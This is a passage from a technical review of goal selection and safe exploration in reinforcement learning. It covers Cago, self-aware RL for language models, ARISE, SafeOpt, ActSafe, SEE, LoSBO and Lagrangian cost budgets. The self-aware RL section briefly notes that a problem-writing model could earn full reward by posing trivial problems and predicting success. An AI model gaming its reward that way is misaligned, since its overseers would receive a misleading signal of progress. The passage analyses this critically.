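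The participants then had to make things they had not seen the machines make. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults picked the extra-small slot on the second machine, compared with a chance rate of one third. They also did better than chance when the machines made hats or light bulbs instead. These results show that people notice control, but they do not establish a preference for it, because anyone who wants a star of a given size has reason to use the machine they can control. Asking participants which machine they would keep was a better test of preference. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults kept the second machine. For play, 59% of the adults did, but the children spread their choices about evenly over all three. Play is the condition closest to free exploration, so the study gives only weak support to the idea that children seek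 empowerment for its own sake. The children also used the random machine more than the adults did, which Yiu and colleagues attribute either to noisier answers or to a greater interest in information.

### Goals along a demonstration

Capability-aware goal sampling (Cago) applies a rough form of reachability to simulated robots that learn from a few recorded demonstrations. When a robot copies a demonstration directly, its small errors accumulate until it reaches situations the demonstration doesn't cover. Cago instead treats the demonstration as a sequence of possible goals and trains the robot on those near the limit of its ability (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*).

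Each episode begins with a randomly chosen demonstration, L steps long, and the simulator resets to its starting state. Every step j of the demonstration has a counter nⱼ. The counter goes up by one whenever the robot's observation comes within a small distance ε of what the demonstration shows at that step. The furthest mastered point is the last step whose counter has reached a threshold λ, for instance 100:

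j* = max{ j : nⱼ ≥ λ }.

The program then draws a goal at random from the steps k in a window around this point,

|k − j*| ≤ δL,

with δ usually set at 10%. If the demonstration has 200 steps and the robot has mastered it up to step 80, the goal will lie between steps 60 and 100. About half of the possible goals are therefore at or behind the mastered point and half lie a little beyond it.

In the "go" phase, the goal-conditioned policy tries to reach the goal until it succeeds or runs out of time. In the "explore" phase, a second policy, trained to imitate the demonstrator's actions, takes over for the rest of the episode. It acts with some randomness but tends to make further progress on the task. Afterwards the program updates the counters and uses the recorded steps to train a world model, a network that predicts what each action will do. The program then trains the goal-conditioned policy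 on attempts simulated in this model, with a reward that rises as the estimated number of steps to the goal falls. At test time there is no demonstration to take a goal from, so another network predicts what the finished task will look like, and the policy uses that prediction as its goal.

The counter is a cruder measure than a success rate, since 100 visits could come from 100 episodes or from 10,000. As Duan and colleagues write the rule, every time step near a demonstrated state adds to the count, so a robot that lingers there gains credit quickly. Visits during the explore phase also count, so the counter partly measures the imitator's ability. The counts never fall, so under their formula j* can stop advancing but can't move back, even if the robot forgets something. Duan and colleagues nevertheless say that the measure shifts towards easier goals when the robot keeps failing. They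 acknowledge that simple counting may not be the best choice for more complex environments, and suggest estimates that include uncertainty.

Cago still worked well on most of the eleven test tasks. Five were robot-arm tasks that an earlier study had classed as very hard, such as pulling a nut off a peg or using a stick to push a bottle. Three required a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to open a door, swing a hammer or turn a pen. The other three included stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole. The robot was rewarded only for success and had 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. Duan and colleagues compared Cago with nine other methods, several of which imitate the demonstrations or use them to pretrain a policy, and tested each method on 100 starting conditions that were not used in its training.

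Cago ended with the highest success rate on nearly every task. The exception was placing an object on a shelf, where GAIL, an older imitation method, did better, though GAIL did poorly on the rest. The most useful comparisons are with Dreamer, the system on which Cago is built, and with PEG, which adds a different way of choosing goals to Dreamer:

| Task | Cago | Dreamer | PEG |
|---|---|---|---|
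| Pushing a bottle with a stick | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Pulling a nut off a peg | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Turning a pen | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

To see which parts mattered, Duan and colleagues changed them one at a time on these three tasks. In one version, the goal was always the end of the demonstration. In another, goals moved along the demonstration at a fixed pace during training, regardless of the robot's progress. Both did clearly worse than the full method. The fixed-pace result is more informative because that version still offers a gradual sequence of goals and lacks only the link to the robot's progress. Removing the explorer, or replacing it with random actions, also hurt performance. The exact settings mattered less. Halving or doubling λ from 100 changed the final success rate by at most 5 percentage points, and halving or doubling the window changed it by at most 6.

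Cago needs a simulator or laboratory that can restore the starting state of a demonstration, at least for objects that the robot can't move. Its success rates also don't account for the damage that failed attempts would have caused in the real world, since a dropped hammer in these simulations earns no reward but breaks nothing.

### Language models that estimate their own success

For a language model, a goal can be a problem to solve, and the model can write the problem itself. This is the setting of self-aware reinforcement learning, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, tested on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for programming. The model alternates between two roles. As generator it writes a short program and predicts how many of eight attempts to work out the result will succeed. As solver it makes the attempts, and running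 the program shows which were right. If μ is the predicted success rate and μ̂ the actual one, the generator's reward for its prediction is

1 − |μ̂ − μ|.

A prediction of 5 out of 8 followed by 3 successes earns 0.75. The formula rewards accuracy at any level of difficulty, so a generator could in principle earn the full reward by writing trivial problems and predicting eight successes. The request for medium difficulty comes from the prompt. The solver's success rate started high and settled at around 60%, which suggests that the problems became harder.

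The average prediction reward rose from about 0.2 to just over 0.6 within roughly 50 training steps, but the average error was still nearly 0.4. A generator that always predicted four successes out of eight would score at least 0.5 on every problem.

When all the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the model has no correct answer to learn from. A filter then determines whether the problem goes to a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The filter averages two scores, one for the problem's predicted difficulty and one for how unfamiliar its text is to the solver, and compares the result with those of recent problems. Under the settings Zhang and colleagues used, the chance of sending a problem to the stronger model is about 6% if its score is one standard deviation above the recent average, and about 93% at 1.6 standard deviations. They describe this as the model recognising its limits and asking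 for help, although the decision comes from a fixed formula that takes the model's prediction as one input. The stronger model received 157 of 12,800 problems (1.2%).

The average score on mathematics tests rose from 21.0 to 32.3, compared with 22.3 for an earlier method, Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a model also writes its own problems but doesn't predict their difficulty. On programming tests, where the model was already strong, the average rose from 51.2 to 53.9. Without outside help the mathematics average was 28.0, so more than half of the gain came from the rest of the method. Choosing problems for the stronger model at random gave 28.4, and doubling the target rate of requests gave 27.9, which suggests that help was useful only when it was selective. The evidence for this is thin, because more than half of the difference between 28.0 and 32.3 comes from a single competition test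 with 40 problems, on which the model that received help solved five more.

A task can also require several abilities at once, and an overall success rate doesn't show which one is missing. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language-model agents that use software tools for long tasks. A second model judges each attempt against a list of specific behaviours, such as whether the agent checked its work. Each behaviour has a pass rate and belongs to one of five broad capabilities. If the pass rate is low, the agent gets written advice on that behaviour during training. Once the rate is high enough, the behaviour comes off the list.

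The pass rates also determine what the agent practises. For each pairing of a task type with a capability, ARISE keeps running totals of passes S and failures F, giving less weight to older results. It then draws a possible pass rate p from the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) and gives the pairing the weight

w = p(1 − p)².

Pairings with larger weights supply more of the training tasks. The weight is largest at p = 1/3, where it is 0.148, compared with 0.125 at p = 1/2 and 0.009 at p = 9/10. ARISE therefore favours tasks that the agent fails about twice as often as it passes. Because p is a random draw, a pairing with little evidence sometimes gets a high weight and sometimes a low one, so the agent keeps testing abilities it is unsure of. Some tasks come from a separate process that looks for behaviours the judge has not yet evaluated.

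Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B this way on 1,728 tasks. Its pass rate on SkillsBench, a test of specialised professional work, rose from 23.4% to 45.6%, while the best of three competing training methods reached 40.2%. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, it rose from 41.6% to 50.6%, against 46.1% for the best competitor. The agent received none of the written advice during these tests. A sampler based only on whether whole tasks succeeded gave a lower SkillsBench result, but still did better than no adaptive sampling. ARISE relies on its judge throughout, and if the judge passes poor behaviour, ARISE will record an ability that the agent doesn't have and stop training it.

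### Abilities that run out

The abilities discussed so far change slowly, over many episodes, but an ability can also disappear in the middle of one. A delivery robot that has dropped all its parcels can't deliver anything, however skilled it is. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard exploration methods handle this badly. In one test, a small car had to build up enough speed to climb a hill and unload its goods at the top. With three common algorithms, the car learned to reach the top but had usually unloaded everything lower down, so it rarely had the chance to discover that unloading at the top earned a reward.

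Their remedy is to multiply an ordinary novelty bonus b(s, a) by a factor that shrinks as the supply runs down:

bonus = b(s, a) × (I(s) + α) / (I_max + α),

where I(s) is the amount left, I_max is the amount at the start of the episode and α sets how much saving matters. Suppose the car starts with 10 parcels. With α = 1, a new place is worth the full bonus to a fully loaded car and one eleventh of it to an empty one. With α = 10, the empty car still gets half. The reasoning resembles empowerment. An agent with more left can reach more future states, and in a world without chance, empowerment over a fixed number of steps is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that time.

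Wang and colleagues tested the bonus against six other methods on nine simulated tasks with limited goods, electricity or both. Agents trained with the bonus learned faster on several of the harder tasks, and on one, in which a four-legged robot makes deliveries, they needed about a tenth as much experience. The agent has to know how much of each resource it has left, which is realistic for battery charge but less so for wear in a joint. The bonus encourages the agent to save resources but doesn't reserve any, so a robot could still use the charge it needed to get home.

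### Abilities that must first be built

An agent must prepare before it can do some things. For example, building a microscope reveals nothing about a cell, but it makes later observations possible. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove that planners that choose experiments by how much information they will yield within a fixed number of steps can do arbitrarily badly when they need to build something first.

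The proof uses a small problem in which an agent must identify a hidden bit, starting with no information about it. The agent can always use a weak probe, which costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2. It can also build a chain of tools, each of which requires the one before. The last tool unlocks a perfect probe, which also costs 1. Suppose the planner looks d steps ahead and the chain has d + 1 tools. The planner cannot reach the perfect probe within d steps, so building the first tool appears to add cost without providing any information. The weak probe provides a little information, so the planner always chooses it and never starts the chain.

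For example, suppose the planner looks two steps ahead, three tools cost 3 each, and γ is 0.02, so the weak probe is right 51% of the time. Building all the tools and using the perfect probe costs 10, while reaching 95% confidence with the weak probe takes about 3,300 tries on average. This gap grows without limit as γ shrinks. A planner that looked further ahead would solve this problem, but for any fixed horizon there is a longer chain on which it fails. Bayes-optimal planning, where it is computationally feasible, would value the tools correctly because it considers the whole future.

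Random exploration might seem to be a way out, since an agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually build the first tool by chance. In the problem as described, this does work. Hassoon and Dredze then add N useless tools at each stage of the chain, with the same cost as the right one. An agent that explores with probability ε₀ now picks the right tool with a probability of at most

ε₀ / (N + 2)

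at each step, because it must choose among the N useless tools, the right one and the weak probe. With ε₀ = 0.1 and N = 64, it would wait an average of 660 steps for each link in the chain. Its other route to the answer is the weak probe, and the cost of that route grows in proportion to 1/γ². By making N large and γ small together, they can make the cheaper of the two routes as expensive as they like, while the best plan still costs the same. Exploration that seeks novelty gets through the tools sooner, but it can't tell which of them matter and may pay for all N at each stage.

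Their own planner, CG-Plan, adds two estimates: the cost of the cheapest set of tools that would make the necessary measurement possible, and the cost of the measurements still needed after that. In 100 simulated circuits with two tools to build at a cost of 3 each, CG-Plan always found the right answer, at an average cost of 9.2. A planner that always chose the most informative next step found it in none of them within a budget of 30. With 10% random actions, no useless tools and a budget of 300, a short-sighted planner found the answer in every circuit, but at an average cost of 139, mostly through weak probes. With even weaker probes, it failed in all ten circuits at each number of useless tools tested, and with 64 useless tools per level it built an average of 24 tools, nearly all useless.

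These problems were designed to be hard for short-sighted planners, and Hassoon and Dredze say the problems don't show how often real research has this structure. CG-Plan also starts with a correct map of which tools unlock which measurements. A general-purpose search given the same map also solved the basic problem, though it needed more computation, so much of CG-Plan's advantage comes from having the map.

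Choosing goals by their success rate has the same difficulty. In this problem, building a tool always succeeds, and the perfect probe is impossible until the chain is complete. A sampler that favours intermediate success rates would give both goals zero weight.

### Why practising at the limit conflicts with safety

One reason to practise at intermediate difficulty is that outcomes vary most there. If an attempt passes with probability p and otherwise fails, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, although half of all attempts then fail. Many methods for training language models compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one pass and one failure is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and 8% at p = 0.99.

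If failures are expensive, variance per failure may be a better guide than variance per attempt. Each attempt brings an expected 1 − p failures, so the ratio is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p,

which favours easier goals all the way up:

| Success rate p | Variance per attempt | Failures per 100 attempts | Variance per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 25 | 0.75 |
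| 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |

Easier goals also need more attempts, and attempts take time. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and each failure costs a further r. The success rate that gives the most variance for the total cost is then

p = 1 − 1/(1 + √(1 + r)).

The best success probability to aim for is 0.5 when failure carries no extra penalty, 0.75 when the penalty r is 8, and about 0.91 when r is 99. A robot that can fall on a mat should therefore practise harder jumps than one that would need repairs after a fall.

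This calculation is only an illustration. Variance is an imperfect stand-in for learning, as the coin toss shows, and none of these studies measured how much an agent learned per failure. Even if variance did measure learning, the choice of goals could do little for safety. Reaching a total variance of 25 takes 100 attempts and 50 failures at p = 0.5, and about 2,500 attempts and 25 failures at p = 0.99. For the same total variance, easier goals never cut the number of failures at p = 0.5 by more than half.

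High variance is not a reason to attempt a task when a single failure would end everything. For the jumping robot with a belief of 0.6, the jump's variance was 0.24, close to the maximum, but the jump was never worth attempting when a fall was fatal.

None of these methods has a rule that forbids an attempt because of the damage it might do. Most of the failures in these studies wasted only some computing time, so practising at a success rate of a third or a half was reasonable there. But an attempt can do harm whether or not it succeeds. If a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the goal, it has still reached the goal, and Cago's counters would go up as usual. Empowerment doesn't account for damage either, since being able to break any one of eight plates gives a robot 3 bits of control. Hassoon and Dredze allow risk to be part of an action's cost, but their planner minimises the expected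 total without setting an upper limit on it.

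## Expanding a region already known to be safe

One family of methods rules out harmful attempts by starting with a small region already known to be safe. The agent measures the safety margin inside the region, works out how quickly that margin could shrink outside it, and adds only points that would be safe even in the worst case. It then measures wherever a good result would enlarge the region, and repeats the process.

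### A case in one dimension

Suppose a robot has one dial, x, and a safety margin g(x) that must not fall below a threshold of 0. The agent does not know g. It does know a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how steeply g can rise or fall. With L = 2, the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. If the agent also knows that g(0) is at least 1.0, then for positive x

g(x) ≥ 1.0 − 2x,

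so every setting up to 0.5 is safe. The agent can now measure at 0.5. If the margin there turns out to be at least 0.6, the safe region grows by another 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3, to 0.8.

An agent that wrongly assumes L = 1 immediately certifies x = 1.0 as safe, even though the true margin there may be −1. Its first trial at this new edge could wreck the robot.

Assuming too large a constant only slows the agent down in this example. Suppose the true margin is g(x) = 1 − 0.8x, which fits both measurements and reaches 0 at x = 1.25. If the agent always measures at the edge of the region and without error, L = 2 moves the edge to 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and then 1.09. Each expansion closes 40% of the remaining gap, and after seven the edge is within 0.05 of the true limit. With L = 4 each expansion closes 20%, and the agent needs fifteen to get that close.

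Real measurements are noisy, so the agent needs a statistical model to turn them into a lower bound. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel, a formula the designer picks, states how closely the function's values at two points should agree given the distance between them. After some measurements, the process gives every x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and grows away from it. The lower and upper bounds are

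l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x),

where β is the number of standard deviations the agent allows for. The bound of 1.0 at x = 0 could have come from a mean of 1.6, a standard deviation of 0.3 and β = 2. With β = 4 the same data would give a bound of 0.4, and the agent could go only as far as x = 0.2.

### SafeOpt

In 2015 Sui and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm, SafeOpt, for tuning a system by trial without ever trying an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write its safe set after t trials as

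S_t = {x′ : l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1}},

where d is distance and h is the threshold. Within this set SafeOpt looks for settings worth testing. A setting qualifies as a potential maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, since it could then still be the best one. It qualifies as a potential expander if its upper bound is high enough that a good result there could certify something new. SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds. So the lower bound determines what the agent may try and the upper bound determines what is worth trying, whereas the UCB rule described earlier uses the upper bound alone.

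In the original SafeOpt algorithm, one function measures both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the algorithm to several separate constraints so that it could tune robots. Engineers have also used SafeOpt and its variants for deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe setting harms a patient. Finding the expanders can take a lot of computing, because the program must compare each safe setting with each uncertified one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) replaces that comparison with an approximation based on the safe region's boundary.

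A region that grows from its edge can't cross an unsafe gap. If the dial is dangerous between 1.25 and 2 and safe again beyond 2, the agent never gets to 2.5, however good that setting is. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only for the best setting the agent can reach from its starting point through safe trials alone. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead accepts a setting if its upper bound clears the threshold. This lets the search cover separate safe regions but allows some violations. Under the model, a setting that barely passes this test is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

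### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can move from any certified setting to any other, but a rover has to drive between locations, and it may roll into a sandy hollow that it can't climb out of, even if every spot in the hollow is harmless. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel proposed defining safety through ergodicity, which here means that the agent must, with at least a chosen probability, remain able to return to where it started. In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues combined a return condition with Gaussian-process bounds on safety.

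Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a recent version for an agent on a grid. They first certify cells as SafeOpt does. They then keep only the cells that the agent can enter in one step from the previous safe region and from which it can return there through certified cells, so they exclude the hollow.

The return condition makes the safe set depend on what the agent can do. A rover with a worn wheel can climb out of fewer places, so its safe set is smaller on the same terrain. But Murali and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about the safety and reward of each cell. If the agent is wrong about what it can climb, their safety proof no longer applies.

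Murali and colleagues are mainly concerned with computing time, which is scarce on a rover. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. They instead estimate each cell's safety with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The program stores running totals for every cell and updates only those within a distance λ of the new measurement, so an update takes the same time however much data there is.

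The drawback is a coarser estimate. The method's error bound is Lλ plus a noise term, and more data reduces only the noise term. With the paper's settings for a 20-by-20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1), the bound for a cell works out to about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08. The method therefore expands the safe region more cautiously and needs more steps. If each step requires a rover to drive, the extra steps could matter more than computing time.

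On that grid, neither the new method, CoLSafe-MDP, nor SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian-process method, violated the safety limit, and both reached similar rewards. A second test used a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, with slopes above 29° counted as unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation.

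Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states on Mars, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674. This can't be a count of distinct cells, since the grid has only 1,600 and one-sixth of them are unsafe. The comparison would be uneven anyway, because the version of SNO-MDP they ran stops expanding the safe region once the best policy no longer heads for its edge. The speed advantage is more believable, since it follows from how the two methods compute.

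### ActSafe and learned dynamics

A program can list every cell of a map, but not every policy that a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters could represent. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a model of the dynamics, which predicts the state that follows each action, and uses the model to judge policies. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a limit d. Cost is a measure of harm, kept separate from reward, such as 1 for each collision.

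The agent considers every model that is still plausible given its data. For each policy π it takes the highest expected cost that any of these models predicts, P(π). A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much more π could cost, given how far its actions differ from those of π′. This is the dial example again, with policies in place of settings. If the limit is 25 and the worst-case cost of a known policy is 18, the agent may adopt policies up to a distance of 7 away. Should more data bring the worst case down to 12, it may go as far as 13.

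ActSafe therefore begins by reducing uncertainty. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs the safe policy that it expects to visit the states where its model is most uncertain. It then pursues reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never reach the best policy, because that policy may lie outside the initial safe set and the reward would give the agent no incentive to enlarge the set.

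The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- the dynamics and the cost have Lipschitz constants, and all policies are continuous;
- the noise is normally distributed, with the same spread everywhere;
- the agent starts with at least one safe policy;
- the dynamics belong to the class of functions that the kernel generates, and have a bounded norm (a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply).

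Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent's policy is also within ε of the best policy reachable by safe expansion.

The limit applies only to expected cost, so a policy that averages 20 collisions per episode against a limit of 25 may still have an episode with 60. The number of episodes the theorem requires also grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64.

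In their first test of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration, while the same algorithm without pessimism and OPAX, an exploration method with no safety rule, both did. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

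The next experiments used Safety Gym, with a simulated robot that sees through a camera. Gaussian processes don't scale to images, so several neural networks learned the dynamics, and their disagreement was used to estimate uncertainty. The program adds this disagreement, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost. With a suitable weight, the sum is a true worst case, but in the experiments the weight was a setting to tune. Training also began with 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the total) in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour.

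After this warm-up, ActSafe exceeded its cost limit much less than three other methods did, though one of them earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward alone, and exceeded the cost limit once.

The theorem doesn't cover these camera experiments. As and colleagues say that the version they analysed is difficult to implement, and that nobody can make a randomly initialised network safe without some prior knowledge. They describe the warm-up as a stand-in for a supervised setting. A robot without such a setting would do damage during the 200 warm-up episodes unless it had another safeguard, such as the cautious prior policy used by a later method, SOOPER.

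### How far the region can grow

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask what is the largest region an agent could ever reach safely. They work with feasible zones, which are sets of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every outcome the agent considers possible leads to a state for which the zone also contains an action. A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall is outside every feasible zone, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

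Their model lists, for each state and action, the next states that are still possible. The zone depends on this list, because fewer possible outcomes leave more actions that are safe in the worst case. The list also depends on the zone, because the agent can collect data only inside it. Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), their algorithm, alternates between the two:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the present model.
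2. Try everything in the zone, and keep only the outcomes that occurred.
3. Outside the zone, strike out every outcome that would require the dynamics to change faster than L allows.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with finitely many states and actions, the process ends at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model changes. They also prove that the zone can grow only if the model rules out some outcome beyond the zone's edge. Since all the data come from inside the zone, ruling out such an outcome requires an assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant, that links what happens inside the zone to what happens outside it.

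The equilibrium may be smaller than the zone found with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Finding every outcome that step 3 could remove is as hard as the clique problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. SEE therefore uses a faster test that may fail to remove some of them, which makes the zone smaller but no less safe.

One of their test problems is an object moving along a line, with 41 positions, 31 speeds and five actions. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73, and the agent starts with exact knowledge of a small area around rest. The results depended heavily on both:

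| Assumed L | Area known at the start | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | default | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | default | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | default | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | default | 1 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | smaller | 2 | 0.44% |
| 1.73 | a single point | 1 | 0.04% |

An overestimate of 16% thus left the agent with almost none of the zone, whereas doubling L in the dial example only slowed it down. The grid probably explains part of this suddenness. At L = 2, two neighbouring state-action pairs may lead to states two cells apart, which any smaller constant forbids. But too much caution can clearly stop an agent for good as well as slow it down. On a simulated pendulum, SEE with its default settings reached about half of the true maximum zone, and Yang and colleagues can't say whether the equilibrium was that small or the quicker test caused the shortfall. These simulations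 had no noise, and the experimenters knew the true dynamics.

### When the constants are guesses

Every guarantee described so far depends on the agent's bounds containing the true function at all points and all times, with the stated probability. A model with this property is well calibrated (the term here concerns the environment, not the agent's beliefs about its own success). *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* notes that in practice calibration depends on the choice of kernel, how well its settings are calibrated, and the assumptions about noise.

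Theory supplies a formula for β, but the formula requires the norm of the unknown function, and older versions give bounds so wide that the agent often can't explore at all. Fiedler and colleagues examined what happens when people skip this calculation. They reported that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically β = 2, 3 or 4.

One experiment used 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, all with a norm of 10. For each function, it drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere. On average, a function left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation of this count across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed far more often for some functions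 than for others. The test was demanding because the measurements came from only a quarter of the interval.

Next they ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, allowing a 1% chance of failure where they used the formula:

| How the program set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with a norm of 2.5 instead of the true one | 1,338 |
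| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant was correct in every run, with a 10% margin, so β alone caused the failures. These rates were measured on one function and wouldn't carry over to a real robot, but they show that a single wrong input to the proof can lead to a 13% failure rate despite the proof's 1% bound.

Nobody knows how to obtain that input. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterising the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Choosing a very large value for safety makes the bounds so wide that the region stops growing, and it isn't clear what would count as very large. Trial and error is unsafe, because the trials that reveal a bad β are the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

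Their remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization or LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The agent adds a point x′ to the safe set if, after measuring a value y at x,

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. A reading of 0.8 at x = 0.5 with E = 0.2 gives the lower bound of 0.6 used in the dial example, and the region extends to 0.8 as before. If L and E are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, with certainty instead of high probability and for any β whatever. The Gaussian process still chooses where to measure, so a poor model wastes trials without endangering anyone.

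In their experiments, LoSBO was safe and, on several classes of functions, performed better than SafeOpt with a correctly calculated β. They have no proof that it always explores well, and suspect there are cases where it doesn't. It also requires the noise to have a hard upper limit, which normally distributed noise doesn't have.

LoSBO still depends on L. An engineer can often put a limit on how fast a quantity could change, but no one can put such a limit on the norm. In their experiment on SafeOpt, however, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which a user wouldn't know. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because the steepest change in the data so far can prove that an assumed L is too small but not that it is large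 enough. The function may be steeper where the agent hasn't been. If the safe region suddenly starts to grow, L could be about right or already too low. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from trials when no failure is acceptable, since those trials would already have to be safe.

Where some failures are tolerable, an agent can do without such constants. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that adjusts its caution according to feedback on whether its trials were safe. For any safety function, it guarantees a chosen rate of violations above zero. At a rate of 1%, about ten in a thousand trials would be unsafe.

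Every version of safe-set expansion needs a safe starting set. If the lower bound at x = 0 had been −0.1, the agent in the dial example would have had no permitted measurement. SEE likewise stops in its first round if the initial zone is empty. As and colleagues suggest taking the first safe policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations, but the guarantee is then only as good as the simulator or the recordings. The proofs certify each new point from earlier ones, beginning with the starting set. If that set includes an unsafe point, the first trial may do harm, and the proofs no longer guarantee that later trials are safe.

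## Limiting total harm with a cost budget

Safe-set expansion needs a safe place to start and a limit on how fast conditions can change, and for many robots nobody can supply either. A cost budget requires less. ActSafe combined a worst-case model with a budget d that limits the expected total cost of an episode. Most methods have no such model and correct the policy after measuring its cost.

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a budget to the ordinary kind. If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

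maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The definition usually discounts costs in the same way as rewards, but discounting suits harm less well. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into the episode counts only 37% as much as one at the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments, defines the constraint with discounted costs but evaluates trained policies by their undiscounted cost per episode.

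With a budget, the designer states the acceptable amount of harm instead of choosing a penalty like the cliff's −100, and the program has to find the penalty that produces that amount. The same penalty can lead to very different amounts of harm on different tasks. For example, one method in CRAX subtracts each unit of cost from the reward. Its final cost was about 10 per episode when a simulated robot had to reach goals, and about 151 when the robot had to push a block.

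### Finding the price of harm

The Lagrangian method treats the penalty as a price, λ, that the program adjusts during training. The policy learns to maximise

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and after each round of episodes the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

Here J_c is the measured cost and η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the measured cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

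Suppose a delivery robot has a short cut through a crowded room that brings 3 extra reward and 2 extra collisions. The short cut pays as long as λ is below 1.5. With d = 25, a measured cost of 40, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.50, the update gives

λ = 0.50 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65.

The robot still takes the shortcut. If its cost stays at 40, the penalty per unit of cost takes seven updates to pass 1.5. With 20 episodes between updates, the robot runs 140 episodes over budget and accumulates 2,100 units of excess cost.

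λ can rise only after a violation, when the measured cost exceeds the budget. For λ to rise by 1.00 at η = 0.01, the measured excesses must add up to at least 100. A larger η reduces this total. With η = 0.1, a single update would take λ to 2.00, but every later change in λ would also be ten times as large, and a noisy measurement could change the policy as much as real harm does.

The swings also continue after the price is about right. Say the robot's cost falls to 20 when it gives up the short cut. The price then drops by 0.05 per update until the short cut is worth taking again, and one round at a cost of 40 raises the price again. In this simplified case, the robot spends one round at 40 for every three at 20. Its average cost is exactly 25, although a quarter of its policies break the budget.

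In 2020 Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the PID controller, which sets the price from three terms:

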